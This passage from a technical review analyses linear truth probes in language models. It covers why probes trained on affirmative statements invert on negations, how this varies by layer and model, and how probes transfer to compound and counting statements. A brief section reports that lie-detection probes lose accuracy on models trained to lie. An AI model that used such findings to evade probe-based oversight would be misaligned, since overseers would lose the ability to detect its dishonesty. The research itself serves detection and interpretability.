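The first score always has the same sign as τ, so the probe classifies affirmative statements correctly. In the second score, the mixed terms cancel whatever the angle between t_G and t_P, so the sign of the bracket depends only on which vector is longer. If t_P is longer, the bracket is negative and true negated statements score below false ones (inversion). If the two are equally long, every negated statement scores zero (flattening). If t_G is longer, the probe ranks negated statements correctly, but when t_G and t_P are at right angles, the gap between true and false statements is smaller than for affirmative statements.

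More affirmative training data won't help, because t_G and t_P always occur as a sum in affirmative statements, so the data can't show how much of the signal comes from each. Other linear probes have a looser version of the same problem. With arbitrary weights w, the score is τ(w·t_G + w·t_P) for an affirmative statement and τ(w·t_G − w·t_P) for a negated one. Training on affirmative statements favors a large sum but doesn't constrain the difference. Logistic regression, for example, can give more weight to whichever direction is less noisy, and its scores on negated statements invert if w·t_P exceeds w·t_G.

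Studies have found all three outcomes. At layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found that t_P explains about 0.38 of the truth-related variance and t_G about 0.10, and affirmative-trained probes at that layer had an AUROC near 0 on negations. At the layer Bürger and colleagues used, the first principal component matched t_G and the second matched t_P, so t_G was probably at least as long as t_P. The formula then predicts flattening or a weak but correct signal, and in their plot the true and false negated statements overlap along t_A. In Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the strongest model Bao and colleagues tested, affirmative-trained probes ranked negated statements better than chance on all six topics, which is consistent with a longer t_G. But Bao and colleagues didn't measure t_G and t_P, so the longer t_G is only inferred from the ranking.

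### The reversal in probabilities

The following numbers are an illustration, not a measurement. Assume that t_G and t_P are at right angles, that every statement follows the formula exactly, and that the probe's weights give a true affirmative statement a score of +4, or a probability of 0.98. A true negated statement then gets

4 × (|t_G|² − |t_P|²) / (|t_G|² + |t_P|²).

Under these assumptions, the share of truth-related variance along each direction is proportional to its squared length, so we can use the layer 7 shares, 0.10 and 0.38, in place of the squared lengths. The fraction is (0.10 − 0.38)/(0.10 + 0.38) = −0.58, and the score is −2.3. The true statement "The city of Paris is not in Egypt" would therefore get a probability of 0.09, and the false statement "The city of Paris is not in France" would get 0.91.

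If the squared lengths are equal, both sentences get 0.50. The table also shows the opposite case, where t_G has the larger share. Each row describes a set of negated statements, half of which are true.

| Squared lengths of t_G and t_P | True negated | False negated | AUROC | Calibration error (ECE) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 and 0.38 (inversion) | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
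| 0.33 and 0.33 (flattening) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.38 and 0.10 (weaker but correct) | 0.91 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.008 |

For the inverted probe, the statements in the bin around 0.09 are all true and those in the bin around 0.91 are all false. The gap is 0.91 in both bins, so the ECE is also 0.91. The Brier score is 0.91² = 0.83.

The flat probe gives every statement 0.50, and half the statements in the set are true, so its ECE is zero even though it can't distinguish true from false. By ECE alone, it scores better than the probe in the last row, which classifies every statement correctly. If 80% of the negated statements were true, the flat probe's ECE would be 0.30.

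An inverted probe's scores contain more information than a flat probe's. Reversing the sign of the inverted probe's scores on negated statements would make its ranking perfect, but this requires knowing that a statement is negated and that the probe inverts on it. A flat probe can't be corrected this way because its scores don't distinguish true statements from false ones.

Real activations also scatter, which raises the flat probe's ECE above zero. Suppose the scores of negated statements are normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 2 and are unrelated to truth. Many negated statements would then get probabilities like 0.8 or 0.1, although half of the statements at every probability level would be true. Their ECE would rise to 0.28 and their Brier score to 0.35. The same scatter would have little effect on the affirmative statements, whose scores average +4 and −4. In practice,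 flattening therefore looks like overconfidence, and the ECE is close to zero only if the scores also cluster tightly around 0.

Pooling the two polarities can hide failures that only separate figures for each polarity reveal. With equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements in the version without scatter, true statements score +4 or −2.3 and false ones score +2.3 or −4. The true statement scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the pooled AUROC is 0.75, even though the probe gets every negated statement wrong. For the flat probe, the pooled AUROC is 0.875 and the pooled ECE is 0.009, which would pass as excellent calibration.

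### Four versions of each fact in Qwen2.5-1.5B

Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, tested the decomposition on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from a different family (about 1.5 billion weights). He wrote each fact in four versions: affirmative and true, affirmative and false, negated and true, and negated and false. He computed t_A and t_N as differences between averages, then obtained t_G and t_P from their sum and difference, as in the least-squares solution above. He chose layer 14 using only the affirmative data and tested on facts he had left out of training.

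| Direction | Test statements | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| t_A | affirmative | 0.981 |
| t_A | negated | 0.079 |
| t_G | negated | 0.954 |

The second row is a nearly complete inversion. The third row shows that true and false negated statements can still be separated in the same activations, but not along t_A. The cosine between t_A and t_N was −0.415. Since t_A·t_N = |t_G|² − |t_P|², a negative cosine means that t_P is longer than t_G, which is the condition for inversion. If t_A and t_N are equally long, t_G and t_P are at right angles and the cosine equals the fraction in the illustration above. The squared length of t_P is then 2.4 times that of t_G, and a probe that scores a true affirmative statement at 0.98 would score a true negated one at about 0.16.

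The formula predicts the sign of the effect correctly but may underestimate its size. If t_A and t_N are equally long and the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative statements and a cosine of −0.415 imply an AUROC of about 0.2 on negated ones. The measured AUROC is 0.079, a stronger inversion. A longer t_N or less scatter among the negated statements would explain the gap. Chance can't be ruled out either, because the study doesn't report how many facts the polarity test used.

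Vicidomini also looked for the second dimension without labelling the statements by polarity. He took the activation differences within true/false pairs, mixing affirmative and negated pairs, and used singular value decomposition, a close relative of principal-component analysis, to find the direction that dominates the differences. At layer 15, this direction had a cosine of 0.959 with t_P and only 0.157 with t_G. He says this recovers the "polarity direction", but t_P is a truth direction that reverses with polarity and doesn't itself separate affirmative from negated statements.

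The formula predicts this result when t_P is longer than t_G. The pair differences are multiples of t_G + t_P and t_G − t_P, and if t_G and t_P are at right angles, the dominant direction of the mixture is that of the longer vector. So the decomposition and the negative cosine largely measure the same fact. Both still differ from the LLaMA3-8B results, where t_G came first and t_P second, and negated statements overlapped along t_A instead of inverting.

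When the data contained only affirmative statements, the second dimension disappeared. On 45 pairs of well-known facts, a classifier with a second direction had an AUROC of 0.931, against 0.938 for the main direction alone. On 250 pairs from CounterFact, a dataset of more obscure facts, the figures were 0.795 and 0.792. Bürger and colleagues' formula implies this result, since t_G and t_P can't be told apart without negated statements.

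The study therefore supports a second dimension that appears with negation, in a model family that Bürger and colleagues didn't test, but it doesn't establish that there are only two. A logistic regression on the full activations beat the single direction on the CounterFact pairs (0.854 against 0.792). The gap was wider on a mixture of CounterFact and TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions (0.841 against 0.638), and Vicidomini attributes much of it to truth directions that vary with the kind of fact. Other parts of the study cover fourteen models, but the polarity test covers only Qwen2.5-1.5B and reports AUROCs without calibration figures. The study also reports results for t_G only on negated statements, so the claim that one direction works for both polarities in this model still needs a result on affirmative statements.

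## How the reversal depends on layer, model and prompt

Whether a probe trained on affirmative statements inverts on negated ones depends on which of t_G and t_P is longer, and this can change from layer to layer within a model. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi trained a logistic-regression probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 1,116 affirmative statements about cities. They tested each probe on held-out affirmative statements and on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia." They measured AUROC, which assesses how well a probe ranks statements but not whether its scores are calibrated.

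### From layer to layer

From layer 4 on, the probes ranked affirmative statements almost perfectly. In layers 4 to 10, their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning they almost always scored false ones above true ones. In the middle layers, probes trained on the same affirmative sentences ranked negated statements well too.

The shares of truth-related variance for t_P and t_G change over the same layers. t_P has the larger share at layer 7 (0.38 against 0.10), each has 0.33 at layer 12, and by layer 16 t_G has the larger share and that of t_P is shrinking.

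Tests that use only affirmative statements can't reveal the reversal, because on those statements layer 7 looks as good as any later layer. Vicidomini used only affirmative data to choose a layer in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the affirmative direction inverts at that layer.

Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture in Bürger and colleagues, which came from layer 12 of a closely related model, reflects a transitional stage of processing rather than a universal property of truth directions. They are right that the two directions are equally strong only briefly. This is less convincing as an objection to the formula, since t_G and t_P can describe all the stages if their lengths are allowed to vary. The formula does seem to fit early layers less well. The two directions' shares of the truth-related variance add up to 0.66 at layer 12 but only 0.48 at layer 7, which leaves about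 half of the variance at layer 7 outside the plane.

They also write that probes in early layers mainly capture sentence polarity. But these probes separate true from false affirmative statements almost perfectly, and a probe that detected only the word "not" would give all affirmative statements about the same score. The early-layer probes must be detecting something closer to whether the city and the country belong together, which is what t_P tracks.

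The evidence for this sequence is strongest in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Poulis and colleagues also tested Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Gemma-2-2b-it and Gemma-2-9b-it, and they describe transfer among simple factual tasks, including negation, as "consistently strong" in all four models, which supports the recovery. But they report the shares of t_P and t_G only for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so the same measurement is still needed in the other three to test whether t_G overtakes t_P partway through the network.

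### The same change as a rotation

Marks and Tegmark's plots for "cities" and "neg_cities" in LLaMA-2-13B show a similar sequence, in which the two directions go from opposite to perpendicular to aligned. The perpendicular plot is from layer 12, whereas most of their other plots of this model are from layer 15.

The rotation and the variance shares describe the same change. If t_G and t_P are at right angles, their relative lengths determine the angle φ between the affirmative direction t_A and the negated direction t_N. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the shares at layer 7 give a cosine of −0.58, or an angle of about 126°, and the equal shares at layer 12 give 90°.

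An angle of 126°, though well short of 180°, can give an AUROC near 0 because AUROC is very sensitive to the angle when true and false statements are far apart. Suppose the average true and average false affirmative statements are five standard deviations apart along a mass-mean probe, the scatter is normal and equal in every direction, and t_A and t_N are equally long. The AUROC on negated statements is then Φ(5 cos φ / √2).

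| Angle between t_A and t_N | AUROC on negated statements |
|---|---|
| 126° | 0.02 |
| 110° | 0.11 |
| 90° | 0.50 |
| 70° | 0.89 |
| 54° | 0.98 |

A gradual rotation can therefore turn a nearly complete inversion into nearly perfect ranking within a few layers. The calculation uses idealized assumptions, but it suggests that when the angle is close to 90 degrees, moving the probe one or two layers could change whether it appears to transfer to negations.

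Reading from a deeper layer doesn't always help. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes gave reversed scores on negated scientific facts even though they read from layers close to the output of LLaMA-30b. The two directions may never align in that model, or they may align in the middle layers and separate again near the output. Measurements at a few late layers can't show which. The best layer also depends on the kind of statement. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained and tested on one-step arithmetic such as "37 + 15 = 52" had an AUROC of only about 0.65 at layer 12, although the city probes had become nearly perfect well before that layer.

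### From model to model

Bao and colleagues compared models, using a single layer from each. For each of six topics, they trained four kinds of probe on the affirmative statements and tested them on the negations of those statements. They number layers from 0.

| Model | Layer | Topics with AUROC above 0.5 on negations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and Chat | 12 and 13 | none of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and Chat | 13 | 4 |
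| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 13 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and Instruct | 12 and 13 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 33 | 6 |

The last column uses their own criterion for success, which is lenient because an AUROC of 0.51 counts as much as one of 0.99. A failure could be either flattening or inversion. None of these counts tests the threshold or calibration.

Bao and colleagues argue from this trend that the inconsistency lies in the language model itself, whereas Levinstein and Herrmann had attributed the failure on negations to the probing technique. Their best evidence is that the four kinds of probe perform almost identically from Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards. If a neural network with hidden layers and a simple difference of averages fail on the same topics, a more sophisticated classifier trained on the same data is unlikely to help.

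The layer is a third possible cause, which this design can't rule out. Poulis and colleagues held the model, the kind of probe and the training sentences fixed, but got an AUROC near 0 at one depth and good transfer at another. Bao and colleagues probed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at layer 13, close to where t_G and t_P are equally strong. Near that point, small differences between topics determine whether each one falls above or below 0.5, so success on four of six topics is unsurprising. A probe a few layers deeper might have succeeded on all six.

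Their method of choosing the layer doesn't prevent this. Like Bürger and colleagues, they took the layer where the average true and false activations were furthest apart relative to the spread, and they pooled the affirmative, negated and compound statements of each topic. When affirmative and negated statements are equally common, t_P cancels out of both averages and only adds to the spread. The measure therefore tends to be higher in layers with a strong t_G, but t_P can still be longer than t_G in the chosen layer. In Llama-2-7B, the measure had a clear peak only for the Spanish translations, so for the other five topics the probes may have had little truth signal to transfer.

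The trend across models could then mean that weaker models reach the aligned stage later than more capable ones, rather than never reaching it. Testing every layer in all of these models would help distinguish the two explanations. LLaMA-30b, which Bao and colleagues didn't retest, would also be worth including.

Other evidence does suggest that the model matters. Marks and Tegmark found that the directions for "larger_than" and "smaller_than" were opposite in LLaMA-2-13B but the same in LLaMA-2-70B. Both models belong to the same family, so a change of developer can't explain the difference. However, the evidence comes from plots of selected layers.

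In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock makes a tighter comparison by testing models before and after fine-tuning. He trained probes on true/false pairs of affirmative city statements and tested them on negated pairs, always reading activations two thirds of the way through the network. In the base versions of OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B, the probes ranked false negated statements above true ones. In the fine-tuned versions, they ranked the true ones higher. The architecture, statements and depth were the same, so the change must come from fine-tuning's effect on the model's activations.

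This supports Bao and colleagues' view that the model matters, but the word "inconsistency" could mislead, because both base models already represented which negations were true. They did so along a direction that the affirmative training data didn't reveal. A different training set would have fixed the probe without changing the model.

### Newer and larger models

Apertus 1.5 is a recent model, so the reversal isn't confined to the LLaMA generation of 2023. Results on other recent models are mixed and harder to compare. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), Haller and colleagues measured how much probe performance fell when they altered true and false statements in several ways. Their models included the 4B and 12B versions of Gemma 3, released in 2025. Negation didn't change the AUROC of their linear or non-linear probes, and they concluded that the representation of truth is stable under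 negation.

This can be consistent with the inversions found elsewhere, since a probe should behave this way if it reads from a layer where t_G dominates or if its training data include negations. But it shows that an inversion found in one model may not occur in another.

*Social Priors* fitted a truth direction on Qwen3-32B, a larger model from 2025. The training data included negations, so the result doesn't show whether a probe trained only on affirmative statements would have inverted.

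*"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) found that mid-layer probes on newer multilingual models, including versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen3, distinguished negated from affirmative sentences with perfect accuracy. Such probes could identify the statements on which an inverting truth probe needs correcting, though they don't measure truth themselves.

The largest model in these tests of transfer from affirmative to negated statements is Llama-3.1-70B, in its base and Instruct versions. Bao and colleagues say they lacked the computing resources to test larger models. Their hypothesis that highly capable models develop a consistent truth direction is therefore an extrapolation when applied to today's largest models.

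Work on lie detection covers a much wider range of model sizes. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested four detectors, two of them activation probes, on 31 open models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion weights. When prompts told the models to lie, all four detectors tended to have higher balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest answers) on more capable models. This fits the trend in Bao and colleagues only loosely, because detecting a lie in a model's answer is a different task from ranking negated statements.

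When Cooney and colleagues trained models to lie instead of prompting them to, the median balanced accuracy of one probe fell from 0.85 to 0.52, close to chance. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the probe still scored many lies higher than honest answers. Part of the loss in accuracy came from a threshold that no longer fit.

### Asking the model to judge the statement

Most truth probes read the activations of a bare statement, without a prompt asking whether it is true. Poulis and colleagues compared this with a prompt that put "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it. They trained new probes on the activations at the last token, the colon, and measured the cosine between their directions and those of the bare-statement probes.

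For simple factual statements, affirmative or negated, the truth direction found when the prompt asked for a judgment was almost at right angles to the one found in bare statements. Differently worded questions, such as whether a statement is TRUE or FALSE, gave similar directions, so an instruction to judge seems to produce a fairly stable direction of its own.

Several control prompts help to identify the cause.

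| Before the statement | After the statement | Direction compared with the bare statement |
|---|---|---|
| Is the following correct? | Answer: | very different |
| Is the following correct? | Answer. | very different |
| Is the following correct? | nothing | closely aligned |
| Read the following sentence. | Answer: | different in most layers, but less so |
| Green table running bright. | Answer: | different in most layers, but less so |

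The third row is the most informative because it shows that the question alone is not enough to move the direction much. There the question comes before the statement, but the probe reads from the statement's own full stop, and the direction hardly changes. In the last two rows, the word "Answer" after the statement moves the direction even when the prefix is nonsense, though a request to judge moves it further. Much of the instruction's apparent effect may come from reading a later token, where the model is preparing a reply.

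The new direction matters for anyone who trains a probe on bare statements and then applies it to statements inside a longer prompt. When Poulis and colleagues applied their bare-statement probes to activations from the "Is the following correct?" prompt, AUROC fell sharply at some layers for both affirmative and negated city statements, but fell less for arithmetic.

Probes sometimes transferred better between tasks when they were trained and tested under the same instruction than when no instruction was used. At layer 25, probes trained on one-step arithmetic already had an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple factual statements without an instruction, and 1.0 with one. For two-step arithmetic, transfer was weak without an instruction and reached 0.96 with one. The nonsense and "Read the following sentence" prompts didn't produce this gain, so the request to judge seems to matter here. The gain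 was less uniform in the Gemma models, where it appeared mainly in probes trained on counting tasks.

These transfer results come from layers at least 60% of the way through the network, where probes trained on affirmative statements already rank negated statements well without an instruction. The results don't show whether an instruction would prevent the inversion in layers 4 to 10.

Laubrock's results suggest that asking the model to judge a statement does not always prevent the reversal. His prompt asked whether the statement was true or false, and his probes read from the last token, where the model forms its answer. Probes trained on affirmative statements still gave inverted scores for negated ones in the two base models. Before fine-tuning, those models also answered questions about negated statements poorly, so the inverted scores may partly reflect the wrong answers the models were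 about to give.

Laubrock traced the improvement in the answers by copying activation vectors between the base and fine-tuned versions of a model. By the middle of the network, the improvement came from the vectors at the tokens after the statement. In lower layers, the vectors at the statement's own tokens also contributed, strongly in one of four models. A probe at the end of the statement and a probe at the end of the prompt can therefore give different results for the same model, and fine-tuning may correct one result more than the other.

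Training on both polarities doesn't remove the dependence on the prompt. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) includes a logistic-regression probe trained on bare statements about cities and Spanish translations, both affirmative and negated. The paper reports that this probe can perform poorly in chat settings, where extra tokens mark who is speaking, and adds a second version trained on statements in chat format. A new prompt can harm a probe by rotating the truth direction, which lowers AUROC, or by causing an offset error, which doesn't affect AUROC.

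## Conjunctions and disjunctions

Truth probes trained only on atomic statements usually rank statements joined by "and" well, and they tend to beat chance on statements joined by "or". But most of this evidence is AUROC scores, and a probe can get a perfect AUROC on the standard test sets without distinguishing "and" from "or".

### How researchers build the test sets

Marks and Tegmark made compound statements from pairs of sentences in "cities". Their conjunctions have the form "It is the case both that [statement 1] and that [statement 2]", and their disjunctions use "either" and "or" instead of "both" and "and". Each set has 1,500 statements. Bürger and colleagues extended this approach to all six of their topics, with 500 statements in each set.

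If each part of a conjunction were true half the time, only a quarter of the conjunctions would be true, and a classifier that labelled them all false would be right 75% of the time. To avoid this, both teams draw each part independently and make it true with probability 1/√2 (about 0.71), so that both parts are true half the time. In Marks and Tegmark's disjunctions, each part is true with probability 1 − 1/√2 (about 0.29). Both parts are then false half the time, so the disjunction is true half the time.

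Bürger and colleagues use independent parts in only one of their disjunction sets, "facts_disj". In the other five, the two parts share a subject, as in "It is the case either that the city of Paris is in France or that it is in Kenya." They make the first part true half the time, choose a wrong country for the second part, and then swap the two countries half the time, so the two parts are never both true.

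| Set | Both parts true | One part true | Neither part true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions | 50% (true) | 41% (false) | 9% (false) |
| Disjunctions, independent parts | 9% (true) | 41% (true) | 50% (false) |
| Disjunctions, shared subject | none | 50% (true) | 50% (false) |

In the sets with independent parts, about 17% of the true disjunctions have two true parts. In everyday English, "either ... or" often means "one or the other, but not both", and a language model that interpreted it this way would treat these statements as false. A probe could then reflect the model's interpretation correctly but not match the label. The shared-subject sets avoid this problem because a city is in only one country, so both parts can't be true. For the same reason, these sets can't be used to test which interpretation a model uses.

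Bao and colleagues reused the sets from Bürger and colleagues but replaced "it" in the disjunctions with the full subject, to match the conjunctions. In all of these sets, both parts of each statement are affirmative.

### What a probe can score without the connective

Most probes take their input from the end of the statement, right after the second part of a conjunction or disjunction. Atomic statements contain only one claim, so a probe trained on them might detect only whether the last part of a compound statement is true.

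Suppose a probe scores each statement only by whether its last part is true, and does this without error. Every true conjunction has a true last part and gets a high score. Among the false conjunctions, 59% have a false last part and get a low score. The other 41% have a false first part and a true last part, so they tie with the true conjunctions. A tie counts as half a correct ranking, so AUROC is 0.59 + 0.41/2 = 0.79. In the shared-subject disjunctions, half of the true statements have a true last part and none of the false ones do, so AUROC is 0.5 + 0.5/2 = 0.75.

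A probe might also score a statement by adding up contributions from its parts. If each true part contributes +1 and each false part −1, a two-part statement scores 2, 0 or −2. True conjunctions score 2 and false ones score 0 or −2, while true disjunctions score 2 or 0 and false ones score −2, so AUROC is 1.0 for each type. Any positive weights on the parts give the same AUROC.

The values below are calculations from the sampling probabilities, not measurements, and they assume that the probe detects the truth of each part perfectly.

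| Score | Measure | Conjunctions | Disjunctions, shared subject | Disjunctions, independent parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last part only | AUROC | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Sum of both parts | AUROC | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sum, threshold at 1 | accuracy | 100% | 50% | 59% |
| Sum, threshold at −1 | accuracy | 59% | 100% | 100% |
| Sum, threshold at 0 | accuracy | 79% | 75% | 79% |

No single threshold works for both connectives, because one true part and one false part make a false conjunction and a true disjunction. "It is the case both that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Kenya" is false, and joining the same two claims with "either ... or" makes a true statement, but the sum of the parts' scores is 0 in both cases. A high AUROC on each set therefore doesn't show that the probe tracks the connective.

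The last row of the table applies to a probe trained on atomic statements. The probe's threshold lies halfway between the scores of true and false statements, so mixed pairs score at the threshold and a little noise determines how each is classified. The resulting accuracies, 79% and 75%, match those of a probe that detects only whether the last part is true.

The error is larger in the probabilities than in the ranking. Suppose the probe gives a true statement a probability of 0.9 and a false one 0.1, and adds the corresponding scores for a compound. Two true parts then get 0.988, two false parts get 0.012, and a mixed pair gets 0.5. The 0.988 is higher than the probability of either part, which is incoherent for a conjunction. All the mixed conjunctions are false and all the mixed disjunctions are true, so ECE is 0.21 on the conjunctions and 0.26 on the shared-subject disjunctions. Pooling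 equal numbers of both lowers ECE to 0.03, because about half of the mixed compounds in the pool are true. As with affirmative and negated statements, researchers need to report calibration separately for each form.

Accuracy can also fail to reveal the problem if researchers first subtract each test set's mean from the activations, as Marks and Tegmark do. In their conjunctions, about 71% of the parts are true, compared with 29% in their disjunctions, so the average sum is 0.83 for conjunctions and −0.83 for disjunctions. Subtracting these means gives a mixed conjunction a score of −0.83 and a mixed disjunction a score of +0.83. A threshold at 0 then classifies both sets perfectly, but only because each set's mean supplies information about the connective that the probe lacks.

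### Transfer from atomic statements

Bürger and colleagues trained a single truth direction on more and more kinds of statement, starting with affirmative statements about cities, and measured AUROC at each step. Adding negated statements made the direction better at separating true from false conjunctions and disjunctions, although none of these compounds contains a negated part. Adding compounds to the training data then helped only marginally, so affirmative and negated atomic statements already supply most of the useful signal.

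Adding negated statements to the training data improves results on compounds, which is some evidence against the last-part shortcut. If the activation at the end of a compound resembled that of its last part, true and false compounds would differ along t_G + t_P, as affirmative statements do. The direction learned from affirmative statements should then work well on compounds, and adding negations shouldn't help much. The improvement suggests that t_G is more reliable than t_P for compounds, as it is for number comparisons in the same model. However, a probe could still be adding up the parts along t_G.

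Bürger and colleagues also found a signal outside the plane of t_G and t_P. After they removed that plane, directions learned from atomic city statements didn't transfer to other topics, but adding conjunctions to the training data restored transfer to other topics' conjunctions and disjunctions. The signal therefore tracks the truth of compound statements across topics, for both connectives. It could represent either the truth of the whole statement or the number of true parts, since both would transfer in this way.

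Their accuracy tests are harder to pass because the classifiers must use a threshold learned from atomic statements. In these tests, TTPD, the classifier built on t_G (see the next section), was more accurate than logistic regression on both conjunctions and disjunctions.

Bao and colleagues trained four kinds of probe on atomic statements about all six topics and tested them on compounds made from the same facts, so the test measures transfer to a new form of statement rather than to new knowledge. The criterion for success was an AUROC above 0.5, which all four probes met on both conjunctions and disjunctions in Llama-3.1-8B. The same four kinds of probe also transferred to both forms in Mistral-7B-v0.1. Across the Llama models, results improved with the model's general capability.

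A probe that ignores the first half of every sentence gets an AUROC of at least 0.75 on these sets, so 0.5 is too low a threshold for success. A probe with an AUROC of 0.7 would pass that threshold but do worse than this shortcut.

Disjunctions were notably harder than conjunctions for animal classes, chemical symbols and Spanish translations. Bao and colleagues suggest that disjunctions are harder for Llama-3.1-8B to interpret. The pronoun can't be the cause, because they had already replaced it with the full subject. The shared-subject design doesn't explain the difference by itself either, since the disjunctions about cities and inventors also use it.

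If a statement's score were a noisy sum of its parts' scores, the noise would explain only a small gap in AUROC between conjunctions and disjunctions. Conjunctions have a slight advantage because some of the false ones have two false parts, which makes them easy to rank below the true ones. If noise lowered AUROC to 0.85 on the shared-subject disjunctions, the same noise would give about 0.87 on conjunctions. A much wider gap would mean either that "or" changes how the model processes the parts or that the probe detects the parts less well in disjunctions.

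*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* reports the strongest results for conjunctions. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes trained and tested on conjunctions about cities reached a nearly perfect AUROC by the early to middle layers. Probes trained on single affirmative statements also transferred well to conjunctions in all four models tested. The paper didn't test disjunctions.

One of its results rules out the last-part shortcut for conjunctions, at least in that model. The probe trained on one-step arithmetic had an average AUROC of 0.96 across affirmative, negated and conjunctive city statements. Even if it ranked the first two kinds perfectly, its AUROC on conjunctions must have been at least 0.86, well above 0.79. Its training data contained no cities, so it can't have learned to associate cities with countries. It could still be adding up the truth of the two parts, which would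 give an AUROC of up to 1.0.

The signal for compounds may also take more layers to develop. Marks and Tegmark found that in LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements separate in plots at later layers when their structure is more complicated, such as a conjunction. A layer chosen for its results on atomic statements may therefore be slightly too early for compounds.

### Language models' own answers

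A probe's errors on disjunctions may come from the language model rather than the probe. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, prompted seven models to label conjunctions and disjunctions "True" or "False". The statements were constructed like those of Bürger and colleagues. The table gives the accuracy of the models' written answers under a neutral prompt.

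| Model | Conjunctions | Disjunctions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 93% | 53% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 95% | 90% |
| Gemma-2-2B-Instruct | 78% | 63% |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 94% | 81% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 89% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 94% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 90% | 55% |

All seven models did better on conjunctions than on disjunctions, where three scored close to 50%. Instructing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to be honest and always truthful made no real difference (52%). Lack of factual knowledge is unlikely to explain the low score, because the same model correctly labelled 97% of the affirmative statements. Model size doesn't fully explain the results either, since Mistral-7B did far better on disjunctions than the larger Qwen2.5-14B.

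An exclusive reading of "either ... or" can't explain these failures. It changes the answer only when both parts are true, which happens in about 9% of "facts_disj" and never in the other five sets. With the six sets weighted equally, the exclusive reading would lower accuracy by about 1.4 percentage points.

A model that accepted a disjunction only when both parts were true would come much closer to the measured accuracy. It would reject every shared-subject disjunction, scoring 50% on those sets and 59% on "facts_disj", for an average of 51.4%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 51.5%. But a model that called every disjunction false would score 50%, so accuracy alone can't distinguish the two explanations. The share of statements that each model called true, broken down by how many parts were true, would distinguish them.

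These results fit Bao and colleagues' suggestion that disjunctions are harder for Llama-3.1-8B, and the much better answers from the 70B version fit the trend they found across models. The comparison is loose, however, because they probed the base version without a prompt and used statements with full subjects in both parts. A wrong answer also doesn't show that the model lacks the information, which may still be present in its activations.

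Long and colleagues also probed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, using the activation just before the model's answer. They trained the probes on affirmative and negated statements, then tested them on six sets of conjunctions, six of disjunctions and two of miscellaneous factual claims. In the Llama model, accuracy on these test sets peaked at layer 16, two layers later than on atomic statements.

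Long and colleagues conclude that a truth direction learned from simple statements generalises to logical forms. This is plausible for conjunctions, but the test pools all fourteen sets, so good results on conjunctions could hide poor ones on disjunctions. Separate accuracies for the two forms would be especially useful for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, because they would show whether a probe can classify disjunctions that the model itself labels only slightly better than chance.

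### Counting

Probes do much worse on counting tasks, which also combine several facts. Poulis and colleagues wrote statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." With only two cities, a model can check whether both are in France, so the task is equivalent to a conjunction. With five cities, it has to count how many are in France and compare the total with the stated number.

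| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| lists of two cities | lists of two cities | about 1.0 |
| lists of five cities | lists of five cities | 0.82 |
| lists of two cities | lists of five cities | 0.57 |

A probe trained on the longer lists reaches 0.82, so the activations do contain a truth signal for these lists, despite the drop to 0.57. But the direction that works for two cities is nearly useless for five. Probes trained on single affirmative statements also transferred poorly to the longer lists, and the low transfer to counting recurred in all four models.

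A probe that summed the parts of a statement would produce the same pattern. With two cities, "exactly 2" is true only when both match, so the number of matches ranks the statements perfectly. With five cities, "exactly 2" is false for both one match and three, so the number of matches is a poor guide to truth and AUROC should be close to 0.5, which the observed 0.57 is. This explanation is far from proven, because a direction unrelated to truth in the longer lists would also give about 0.5.

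Poulis and colleagues favour a different explanation, that truth directions fail when a model has to compute and keep track of intermediate results. They also tested lists of three and four cities. For probes trained and tested on the same list length, AUROC fell once lists had three cities, and longer lists lowered it only a little more. They acknowledge that their harder statements are also longer, but if length were the main cause, AUROC should have fallen much further as the lists grew.

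Arithmetic supports their explanation. For "37 + 15 = 52" to be true, the result must exactly match the stated number, as with "exactly 2". Probes still work on one-step equations in late layers, but they get worse when the model has to carry an intermediate result. A probe trained on two-step equations had an AUROC below 0.65 on three-step ones. Requiring an exact match therefore isn't enough to make a linear probe fail, and the calculation before the match seems to be the harder part.

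The truth signal is also much smaller in the counting tasks. At layer 25, the direction of a probe trained on one type of statement accounts for 29% of the variance in that type's activations for conjunctions, 17% for single affirmative statements, 3% for two-city lists and 1% for five-city lists. The two-city probe can still rank statements almost perfectly because a small signal is enough when little else varies in the same direction. A small signal is easier to lose, though, when the form of the statement changes.

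### Tests that could reveal the connective

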